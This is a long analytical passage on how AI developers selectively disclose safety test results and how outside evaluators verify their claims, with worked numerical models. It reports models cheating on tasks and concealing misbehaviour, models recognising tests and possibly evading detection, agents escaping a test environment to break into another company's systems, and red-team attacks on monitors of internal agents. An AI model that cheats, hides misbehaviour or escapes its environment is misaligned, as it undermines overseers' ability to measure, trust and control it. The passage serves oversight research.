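To see how the gap becomes so large, suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of four task lengths and cheats more often on longer tasks.

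| Task length | Solved fairly | Cheated | Failed | Success rate if cheating is a failure | If discarded | If a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 0 | 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 4 hours | 7 | 1 | 2 | 70% | 78% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 4 | 4 | 2 | 40% | 67% | 80% |
| 64 hours | 1 | 8 | 1 | 10% | 50% | 90% |

Under the strict rule, the success rate falls below 50% at about 10 hours. If the evaluator discards the cheating attempts, the rate falls to 50% at 64 hours, but that figure depends on only two attempts. If cheating counts as success, the rate never falls to 50%, so the horizon is beyond the longest task. METR had the same problem with its real data, since discarding the cheating attempts left it with no results for several informative long tasks.

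A developer that could publish only one of these numbers could choose the one that suited it without lying. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest estimate is more than twenty times as long. To correct for the developer's choice, a reader would need to know the scoring rule and how often the model cheated. Knowing how many tests the developer ran was enough in the earlier examples, but it would not help here.

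METR published all three estimates and said that none was a robust measure. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond its competitors, based on the long-run trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so the outside evaluator relied partly on the developer's own figures. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the post, though METR says their review did not change any of its conclusions.

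### Missing details in chemical and biological tests

A similar choice affected the report on OpenAI's o3 model. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe a virology test on which o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% when they had to pick a single correct answer. The test's designers later ran both models in a harder format that required finding every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. These results showed some progress in a dangerous skill that was not visible in the single-answer scores.

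The designers published their recommendation of the harder format only after the o3 report had come out, and OpenAI had stated which format it used, so it did not necessarily choose that format because the number was more reassuring. OpenAI also made its results on another benchmark easier to interpret by clearly explaining how it had changed the questions from multiple choice to open-ended answers.

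Reed and colleagues compared three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a standard that lists what developers should say about their chemical and biological benchmarks. They chose the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed available. For most tests, two of the three authors independently graded each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. All three then discussed the grades, settled the few remaining disagreements by majority vote and asked the companies to comment.

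Of the 23 criteria in their tally, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one report, and seven were met by none. The reporting on individual tests met a smaller share. The o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another, counting partial credit. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. The sample consisted of unusually detailed reports, so these figures probably overstate how much the industry disclosed at the time, and they don't cover reports published since.

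The Gemini report gave scores for earlier Gemini models but not for human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, but it changes how worrying the scores look.

None of the reports gave full details of how the developer had elicited the model's best performance. Developers want high scores on ordinary product tests, but they may prefer low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, which they can get by using weak prompts or too few attempts. Readers need those details to tell whether a model was incapable or the developer didn't try hard enough. Under the disclosure models, a developer that had not tried hard would withhold them, but a developer protecting its methods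 would probably do so too.

The reports also did not include sample questions or state what result would have proved their conclusions wrong. Sample questions can contain hazardous information, and publishing them can let later models train on the answers. These reasons apply much less to the second omission, because a developer could usually state what result would prove its conclusion wrong without revealing sensitive information. Still, the three reports predate STREAM, and developers may not have thought to include such a statement.

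*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (November 2025) covered a wider range of subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and labor. It compared 186 release reports by developers with 183 post-release evaluations. Developers' reports were sparse, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact had declined over time. Outside researchers covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly, but they couldn't supply facts that only the developer has, such as where its training data came from. Developers told interviewers that such disclosures often get low priority unless customers or regulators want them. That explanation fits the model of costly disclosure better than the hiding of bad results, since a developer that expects no benefit from a figure has little reason to spend time producing it.

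### Results before and after safeguards

A safety test can measure what a model can do before safeguards are added or what it does once they are in place. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) reviewed public reports in March 2025 and found that companies rarely gave both results.

| Developer and models | What the reports contained |
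|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Results before and after safeguards |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Results from a "low-refusal" version, but none after safeguards |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | Results after safeguards only |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | One sentence on chemical, biological and similar risks, without saying which version Meta had tested |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba | No detailed results of either kind |

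Evidence on both capability and safeguards is useful because the two interact. Suppose a model's dangerous capability is d, its safeguards stop a share s of dangerous requests, and the expected harm is d(1 − s). Either low capability or strong safeguards can make the model safe, so this is a submodular case. If readers already believe that safeguards stop 90% of requests, proving that capability is 0.4 instead of 0.8 lowers their estimate of expected harm by only 0.04. Without safeguards, the same proof would lower it by 0.4. A developer with trusted safeguards therefore gains little from documenting low capability, even if it has nothing to hide.

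That reasoning fails if users can remove the safeguards, because s then falls to zero and only capability matters. Bowen and colleagues noted that Google let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 on any data, which made its safeguards trivial to remove. They also acknowledged an innocent reason for missing results. Some developers train for usefulness and refusal at the same time, so a version without safeguards may not exist until somebody builds it for testing.

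Practice has since changed, at least at the leading companies. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic reports tests without production safeguards, tests of the safeguards, and results from a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training. In early 2025, outside evaluators mostly saw models with safeguards on, but they have since gained access to models without them. For example, OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the final one.

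### Changes to the rules

Many findings in a system card compare a model with a threshold, such as CB-2. The developer sets the threshold in its own safety framework, a document that says which capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do if a model has them, so "below the threshold" can mean different things in different cards. Anthropic listed new thresholds for AI R&D and novel weapons among the policy changes in its August report, and a reader comparing cards from before and after those changes has to account for them.

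Developers don't always point out changes to the commitments in their frameworks. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every retrievable public version of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A change counted as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how binding it was, what the developer would disclose or what followed from a result. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn of the change.

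Under a strict standard, which requires the account to identify both the change and its direction, 64% of material changes counted as undisclosed. Under a lenient standard, which accepts any mention of the commitment or its class, 30% did. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Under the strict standard, 70% of these were undisclosed, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened one.

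The theory of selective disclosure predicts this pattern, in which good news is more visible than bad. But the developers were not withholding evidence in the sense used in the theoretical models, because in most cases anyone could obtain both versions and compare them. The omission affects readers who don't make that comparison. In theory, a diligent receiver would make the omission pointless, but the receivers in the urn experiment did not fully correct even for selection they knew about.

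Another possible explanation is that the people who write a changelog may not know about every edit. Zhu argues that this would leave gaps but wouldn't explain why changelogs omit weakenings more often than strengthenings. It might explain the difference if a new commitment is easier to notice and describe than the absence of an old one.

The numbers also depend on difficult judgments. One of Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding, and the study includes Anthropic's own frameworks. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and changed 60 codes, mostly in the developers' favor, but no one else coded the data independently. Repeat runs of the model largely agreed, which shows that the coding is consistent but not that it is correct. Zhu's rules counted a change as a weakening if it weakened a commitment in one respect and strengthened it in another, which raises the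 share of weakenings.

Marked-up comparisons avoid the problem, and Anthropic has published one with every revision of its main safety policy since version 2.2. The comparison for the revision that Zhu traced in full showed all five material changes. Under the strict standard, Anthropic's written summaries alone would have left two of the five undisclosed. But the company has withdrawn three earlier versions of another document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so readers can see what Anthropic says it changed but can't check this against the old text.

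### Internal use

Reports on internal use are the hardest for outsiders to check. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of what developers should report, including how long models work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether the developer has tested if a model can fool its monitors. The paper doesn't measure how much developers currently omit.

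They accept several reasons for keeping such facts private. Details about computing power could reveal a company's strategy, and news of a shift towards internal use could push competitors to speed up. A description of the monitoring could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, to evade it. They think summaries, delays and confidential reports would deal with most of these concerns, but are less confident about facts that would only make the developer look bad. Hiding unfavourable facts is the only motive on their list that matches the disclosure models, and the public can't tell omissions made for that reason from the others.

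Even published figures about internal use can give opposite impressions. Charnock and colleagues cite an Anthropic disclosure that staff were on average four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview. In the Opus 5.5 card, the company reports no sustained doubling of its pace of development. The figures concern different models and different quantities, and both can be true. If AI makes half of the work four times as fast but doesn't speed up the other half, such as waiting for training runs, the whole project goes only 1.6 times as fast (1/(0.5 + 0.125)). AI would have to speed up two thirds of the work fourfold to double the overall pace.

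### What silence can mean

The unraveling argument assumes that the receiver knows what evidence exists and that the sender is free to show it. Neither assumption holds reliably for safety tests. A developer that reports no result for a test may have got a bad one, never run the test, or considered the result too dangerous to publish.

Suppose 30 of 90 developers have a dangerous model. Developers that test their models publish a good result unless they have a reason for secrecy, and they stay silent about a bad one.

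| Situation | Silent developers | Of these, with a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| All 90 run the test | 30 | 30 (100%) |
| 60 run it, of which 20 have a dangerous model | 50 | 30 (60%) |
| The same, but 10 keep a good result secret because the details are hazardous | 60 | 30 (50%) |

Before hearing anything, a regulator would put the chance of danger at 33%. In the first row, a developer's silence makes her certain of danger. In the last row, silence raises her estimate only to 50%, and a third of the silent developers know they have a bad result. Punishing every silent developer in that case would mostly punish those that hadn't run the test or had a good reason for secrecy.

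A reader can learn more from an omission if she can rule out one of the possible reasons for it. A developer can often say whether it ran a test without revealing the result, and it can show hazardous details to a trusted third party. An omission is more informative when the missing information would be safe to publish and would require no further testing. For example, a company that publishes a benchmark score without the human score can't cite secrecy as the reason if the human score is already public. Even then, the reason may be carelessness or a lack of time.

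### Investors and regulators read the same card

In the classic disclosure model, the sender wants every receiver to think its score is as high as possible. An AI developer may want investors to think that its model is highly capable and regulators to think that it isn't. Assuming the worst about an undisclosed score would then lead investors to infer that the model is weak and regulators to infer that it is dangerously strong.

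*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) showed that adding a second audience can make a speaker more or less honest. Suppose a model's capability is either high or low, and its developer gains if investors think it is high but loses if regulators do. Investors' money is worth more to a developer whose model really is capable, because that developer can use the money to win customers.

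| True capability | Gain if investors believe "high" | Cost if regulators believe "high" | Net gain from saying "high" in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Low | 2 | 3 | −1 |

If the developer can talk to each audience separately, it tells investors that its capability is high and regulators that it is low, whatever the truth is, so neither audience learns anything. If it has to make one public statement, it claims high capability only when that is true, so both audiences can believe the claim.

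This depends on the payoffs. If investors' belief were worth 5 to both types, every developer would say "high" in public and the claim would be uninformative. A public audience can also prevent honest reporting that would have been possible in private. Suppose regulators help developers of highly capable models to secure them, and this help is worth 1 to a developer that needs it and −1 to one that doesn't. A private report to the regulator would then be honest. But if investors heard it too, a developer with low capability could claim to have a highly capable model, gaining 2 from investors' belief and losing 1 from the unneeded help, for a net gain of 1. The theory therefore doesn't always favor public statements over confidential ones.

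Anthropic addressed both investors and regulators on the day it released Opus 5.5. It says on the launch page that a tester used the model to migrate 680,000 lines of code in less than a day, which would have taken an engineering team weeks. It says in the card that the model remains far from able to replace its research scientists and engineers. These statements are compatible, because moving existing code is a much better defined task than research. Investors and regulators can read both statements, which makes it harder to tell each group a different story.

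### What the developer doesn't know

Nearly all the theoretical models assume that the sender knows its own type, or at least knows the result of any test it has run and what it means. AI developers may not know how their own models will behave. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its risk report that its models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might more often recognize that they are being tested, than it believes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that ordinary capabilities aren't getting easier to measure.

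A seemingly good result can be a bad sign. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported cheating and attempts to conceal misbehavior by GPT-5.6 Sol, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR says it could become more concerned if a future model showed far less bad behavior, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in detected violations, like the 85% reduction for Opus 5.5, is good news only if the tests are still as likely to catch violations.

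Suppose one model in ten has a serious hidden flaw, and a test never raises a false alarm. If the test catches the flaw 80% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 2%. If the model usually recognizes the test, so that the test catches the flaw only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 8%. A developer that doesn't know which case it is in can honestly publish every result it has and still leave readers far too confident in the model. Stricter disclosure rules wouldn't correct this, because the developer isn't hiding anything.

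## Outside verification of AI developers' safety claims

An outside evaluator can confirm what a developer reports and run tests that the developer never ran. How much the public learns depends on which dimensions the evaluator examines, who chooses them, who pays, what the evaluator publishes and whether the developer can block publication. AI companies and evaluators tried several arrangements in 2026, and publication caused the most open disagreement.

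### From testing models to auditing companies

Most outside evaluators have given a model tasks before its release and scored the answers. These tests measure the model's abilities but not how its developer monitors it, secures it or uses it internally. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a much wider audit, in which outsiders with deep access to non-public information verify a company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. It would include models that the company uses only internally, since these can do harm without reaching a customer.

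Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly vouch for one system. Much of what such an audit attests to is therefore soft information that the auditor passes on. At the highest level, the auditor can rule out that the company has deceived it about anything important. They recommend the first level, the best of current practice, for all developers no more than about a year behind the state of the art, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two levels aren't feasible yet.

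Auditors would set their own criteria instead of confirming measures the company had chosen. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Its board and executives, and sometimes regulators, would get the full report, while the public might see only a summary or a redacted version. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to seek out lenient auditors, and a separate body would supervise the auditors.

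Actual access has been much narrower. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time. Even good access has limits. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to get results that are informative outside the specific test settings. An audit can therefore provide hard evidence about a test score but leave readers uncertain about how the model will behave in use.

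### Evaluators inside the company

In an embedded assessment, evaluators get roughly the access of an employee, usually while working in the developer's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first one to March 2026. In that assessment, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks on a similar exercise at OpenAI in the autumn and also found new vulnerabilities.

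Between these two exercises, METR and Redwood investigated a July accident in which OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six, over three visits. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) adds that the team had only three researchers, worked on seven questions agreed in advance, and couldn't query the main model involved.

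The missing transcripts show one advantage of a longer stay. These investigators could compare what they had with what they expected, ask for more and come back, whereas an evaluator with a single batch of files may never find out what is missing from it.

Charnock and colleagues want future assessments to run continuously and to cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls on those agents, and whether models pursue the goals their developers intended. Evaluators would get the same access as employees who do similar work, plus anything else they asked for unless the developer had a specific reason to refuse. They would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, listing any recommendations the developer hadn't addressed, and take serious concerns to the company's board or another oversight body. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and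 meat production.

Such an assessment is close to a check, because the evaluator can hear the developer's claims before deciding what to examine. But the developer still chooses the evaluator, so it also has the weaknesses of certification.

Outside evaluation has substantial drawbacks for the developer. Evaluators may accidentally see trade secrets, and somebody has to supervise them and answer their questions. They may also find something that exposes the company to lawsuits. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that a firm that documents its system's limitations shows regulators, plaintiffs and competitors where it is weak, and that a documented but unaddressed risk can hurt the firm more than one it never acknowledged. Unlike an auditor's fee, which is the same for every firm, this harm is greatest for firms with the worst results. Those firms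 therefore have an extra reason to stay silent, so silence is a worse sign than it is in the model with a fixed fee.

### Tests with hidden questions

A developer that has seen the test questions can train its model on them, and the model can then get a high score without having the skill being tested. An evaluator can prevent this by running the model on its own computers, but then the developer has to hand over the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot at Google DeepMind that avoided both problems. A Gemini Flash Lite model answered confidential test questions inside a protected computing environment, which hid the questions from Google and the weights from the evaluators. The partners were Singapore's AI Safety Institute and three organizations that work on testing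 or privacy: OpenMined, AVERI and MLCommons.

The check is effective against preparation because the evaluator's choice of questions stays unpredictable. But the method covers only what a set of questions can measure, so it can't help with monitoring or internal use. It also doesn't stop a model from recognizing that it is being tested. Google's announcement gives no scores and doesn't cover fees or publication rights, so it is unclear whether a partner could publish a bad result.

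### How much access an audit needs

Since developers resist giving access, Goyal and colleagues asked what could replace it. They simulated three kinds of audit and varied three resources: access to the model's internal calculations, the number of queries, and the size of the "probe", a small neural network they trained to do the auditing.

| Audit question | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
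| How differently does the model treat two groups on average? | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger probe |
| Did the developer report the model's real answer, or its answer to a different input? | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to internal calculations |
| Is the model's reply a lie? | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to one internal layer, with modest gains from more queries and a larger probe |

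In the first task, a developer that wants to protect its model's internals can give the auditor more queries instead. This substitution is much less feasible in the second task. The second task also relates most directly to the disclosure models, because an auditor who can't tell whether the developer has switched the answers doesn't have hard evidence. When the probe had to detect kinds of lies that it hadn't trained on, a larger probe helped, but more access didn't always help.

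The results come from narrow tasks, and two of the three use very small models. The researchers also trained their probes on examples with known answers, which an auditor looking for an unknown flaw does not have. Other methods might do better with the same resources, so the experiments measure only the minimum an auditor could achieve.

### Who pays the evaluator

METR works without payment, so it avoids a rating agency's incentive to please its customers, though METR's *Featured Research* says that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units in which companies measure the use of their models. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Few evaluators have that much support, and CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asking who will pay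 for the rest. The first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named was Faculty, a business owned by the consulting company Accenture.

An evaluator that takes no money from developers still depends on them to invite it back. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its need for good working relationships influenced the project. For example, it let companies leave the project silently and set a relatively high bar for contesting their redactions. METR and Redwood also acknowledge that they didn't want to deter developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents, and that this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted their report on the Hugging Face investigation.

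METR has nevertheless published findings unfavorable to its hosts. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on the automation of AI research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey whose sample size, questions and framing made it weak evidence about the overall risk. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic wouldn't have published this, so the review is good evidence of some independence, though it can't show how many smaller criticisms METR left out.

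### Who controls what the public reads

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as recently as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, because they feared trade secrets would reach rivals.

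Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said that it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports, that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions. Redaction and approval may differ little in practice, because information that a company considers a trade secret can also be what a reader needs to judge a model's risk, and a broad right to redact it would work like a veto.

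Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* summarizes the terms for three levels of access that Anthropic announced on October 15. Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. The table compares these terms with those of earlier projects.

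| Arrangement | What it covers | Developer's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's report on four companies, February–March | Risk that AI agents deliberately cause harm inside the company | Could approve the use of non-public evidence and leave silently, but had no editorial control |
| Hugging Face investigation, July–August | Seven agreed questions about one incident | Could redact non-public information |
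| Anthropic's first level | A narrow question | Must approve publication |
| Anthropic's second level | More information | Can redact, but the evaluator may publicly challenge redactions |
| Anthropic's third level, used by METR | Employee-like access | Can make narrow redactions, which METR may publicly challenge |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the first level. It is reviewing the claims about chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. The case for secrecy is strongest on this subject because a careless report could help someone build a weapon. But this is also the subject readers are least able to check, so they have to trust a review that Anthropic can stop. Anthropic says it may give SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review.

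Readers can learn a lot about redactions from someone who has read the original. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the redactions on four criteria. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also drew on five passages missing from the public version of the February report, and on a draft of Anthropic's internal review. Through this kind of review, readers learn whether a trusted outsider found the secrets damaging, without seeing the secrets themselves. It doesn't catch everything, and METR acknowledges in its report on the four companies that some interesting supporting details were removed without any note in the text.

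The disclosure models suggest why the right to mention a missing report matters so much. The following figures are inferred from those models and don't describe real developers. Suppose 30 of 100 developers have a serious flaw. Half of the flawed developers and half of the others commission an audit that never makes a mistake. Developers can block publication, so the 15 with bad reports do.

| What readers know | Developers without a published report | Of these, with a flaw |
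|---|---|---|
| Only the published reports | 65 | 30 (46%) |
| Also who had an audit | 15 with a blocked report | 15 (100%) |
| | 50 without an audit | 15 (30%) |
| The same, but developers also block 10 good reports to protect secrets | 25 with a blocked report | 15 (60%) |
| | 50 without an audit | 15 (30%) |

If the evaluator may announce that an audit took place, a developer reveals as much by blocking a bad report as by publishing it. Readers can infer less from a blocked report when developers also have legitimate reasons for secrecy, as the last two rows show. The evaluator can fix this by publishing its conclusion and letting the developer redact only the details.

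Abolishing the veto may achieve nothing if audits are voluntary. A developer that knows about its flaw can avoid a bad report by not commissioning an audit. The 15 flawed developers that would have blocked their reports then join the 50 without an audit, and readers again see 65 silent developers, 46% of which have a flaw. The veto matters most when a developer doesn't know what the audit will find or can't refuse one.

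Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive company information, and two of them said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whatever the reason, the dismissals may make staff more cautious. In the cheap-talk models, a receiver can learn far more from two informed senders with different interests than from one, and a company's employees are the obvious second sender. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter calling for protection from retaliation, broad access and independent control over findings.

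### Voluntary pledges and legal duties

Most of these arrangements are voluntary. On September 29, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Under one of its four measures, companies are to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord doesn't specify how the reviews should work, so each company can decide what its evaluator sees and whether the public gets a report. A company could keep its promise by hiring a firm to examine one safeguard in private.

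The European Union goes further in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must ensure that qualified, independent outside evaluators test their models. The code calls for "appropriate" access but, as Charnock, Tlaie and their coauthors point out, doesn't define the term. A developer and its evaluator could disagree on every project about what access is appropriate.

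Illinois has the most direct requirement. Its law SB 315 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. From 2028, they must also hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with that section of the law, so they can't avoid a bad result by skipping the audit. But the developer hires the auditor and could shop for a lenient one. The audit also concerns compliance, so if the auditor mainly compares the developer's conduct with its own framework, a company with modest promises could pass more easily than one with ambitious promises.

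In California, SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" but doesn't cover most of what an audit would examine. Goyal and colleagues write that even the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger mandatory reporting, because the law defines these incidents narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk outside an evaluation. Two California bills from 2025 concern the verifiers. As introduced, SB 813 offered some legal protection to developers certified by a state-approved private body, and AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enroll with the state. Legal protection would give developers a reason to seek certification, but it would also make lenient certifiers more attractive to them, so the state would have to supervise certifiers closely.

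### What buyers do with a partial label

A market experiment shows how people use a label that covers one dimension of an AI system's quality. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) recruited 330 people online and gave each of them 30 yes-or-no decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten cents.

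Some of the ten systems were "lemons", a term economists use for bad products that look like good ones. Good systems were right 90% of the time. According to the payoffs in the paper, lemons were right 15% of the time. Each system had an accuracy score and a data-quality score, and good systems scored high on both. All lemons had poor data quality, but a third of them had a high accuracy score. The systems changed after every decision, so nobody could find a good one and keep using it.

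Participants saw no scores, only the accuracy scores, or both. The first two versions each had 50 participants in markets with three, six and nine lemons. Only 30 people saw both scores, all in the market with nine lemons.

A buyer who sees only accuracy scores should rule out every system with a low score. If three of the ten systems are lemons, eight have high scores and seven of those are good. If nine are lemons, four have high scores and only one of those is good. The expected gains in the table are calculated from the stated accuracies and compare delegating with answering alone, assuming a participant alone is right 55% of the time. The paper's own figures differ somewhat in the markets with three and nine lemons but have the same signs.

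| Lemons among the ten systems | Expected gain from delegating, without scores | With accuracy scores | Decisions that participants delegated | Extra coins per ten decisions with accuracy scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.75 coins | 7.7 coins | 60% | 36 |
| 6 | −3 coins | 3 coins | 48% | 24 |
| 9 | −9.75 coins | −6.4 coins | 33% | 8 (not statistically significant) |

Accuracy scores helped participants choose better systems. The scores reduced the odds of picking a lemon by about 91% in the market with three lemons, 60% with six and 55% with nine. They didn't significantly change how often participants delegated. With six lemons, the scores made delegation worthwhile when it otherwise wasn't, but participants delegated about as often as without them. With nine, delegation wasn't worthwhile even with the scores, and participants still delegated about a third of their decisions.

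Participants who saw both scores could identify the one good system with certainty. They earned 91 more coins per ten decisions than those who saw no scores, equivalent to about three more correct answers. Yet they delegated only 58% of their decisions, and earned about 147 fewer coins over the whole experiment than if they had always used the good system. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish for control and lingering distrust as possible reasons.

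This is encouraging evidence for partial disclosure in an ordinary consumer market, but much weaker evidence about frontier developers. The sellers in the experiment were simulated and couldn't choose what to reveal, so the study didn't test selective disclosure. The labels were always truthful, and participants knew how often a lemon had a high score. Participants also bore the consequences of their mistakes and learned the right answer after every decision, whereas a failure of an AI developer's safeguards may be rare and may hurt people who never chose the product. Finally, a low accuracy score always meant a bad system, whereas for a dangerous capability a high score may be the worrying result.

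### What the models predict about audits

The predictions here are inferences from the models in earlier sections, and nobody has tested them on AI audits. The first is that free audits won't necessarily become universal. In the certification model, senders had no reason to accept even a free certificate if the receiver already believed their admissions of bad news. METR doesn't charge for its work, but the host still has to give up staff time and risk leaks and lawsuits. Developers with good practices should therefore volunteer first. METR and Redwood found new weaknesses at both companies where they tested monitoring, and if this prediction is right, companies that haven't volunteered probably have more weaknesses.

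The earlier finding that free certificates can remove a developer's reason to test applies less to embedded assessments, because an evaluator that runs its own tests produces new evidence even if the developer would not have looked for it.

An audit of one dimension may also lead readers to trust a developer more than they should on the others. Suppose a company's internal use of AI is safe only if its monitoring and its security controls both work. The monitoring has a 90% chance of working and the security controls have a 60% chance, independently. The company then has a 54% chance of being safe, which rises to 60% if an audit confirms that the monitoring works. A reader who takes the audit as approval of the whole company would put the chance near 100%. The market experiment is only partly reassuring. Its participants didn't delegate more when they saw one score, but they also didn't delegate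 less where the score deserved little trust.

Unpredictable checks should help if there are enough of them. In the earlier example of a developer lacking one of ten needed safeguards, a single random check usually missed the gap. An evaluator that examines three safeguards at random has a 30% chance of finding it. If the evaluator draws three at random from all ten every quarter, the chance of finding the gap within a year is 76% (1 − 0.7⁴). A fixed schedule could cover all ten within a year, but the developer could repair each safeguard just before its turn and neglect it afterwards. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced assessments as one option for timing. An evaluator who works in the building all year can conduct them more easily than one who has to arrange a visit.

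A narrow audit can still be better than none. In the example with two safeguards, suppose the developer repairs any fault that the auditor finds in its monitoring. The true chance of safety then rises from 54% to 60%, even if the public never sees a report. But the developer might move effort from security to monitoring because only monitoring gets attention. If this lowers the chance that security works from 60% to 50%, the chance of safety falls to 50%, which is worse than with no audit. The break-even point is a 54% chance that security works, so a fairly small shift of effort can cancel the benefit. An evaluator who spends most of her time on monitoring can discourage such a shift if she is also free to inspect security without warning.
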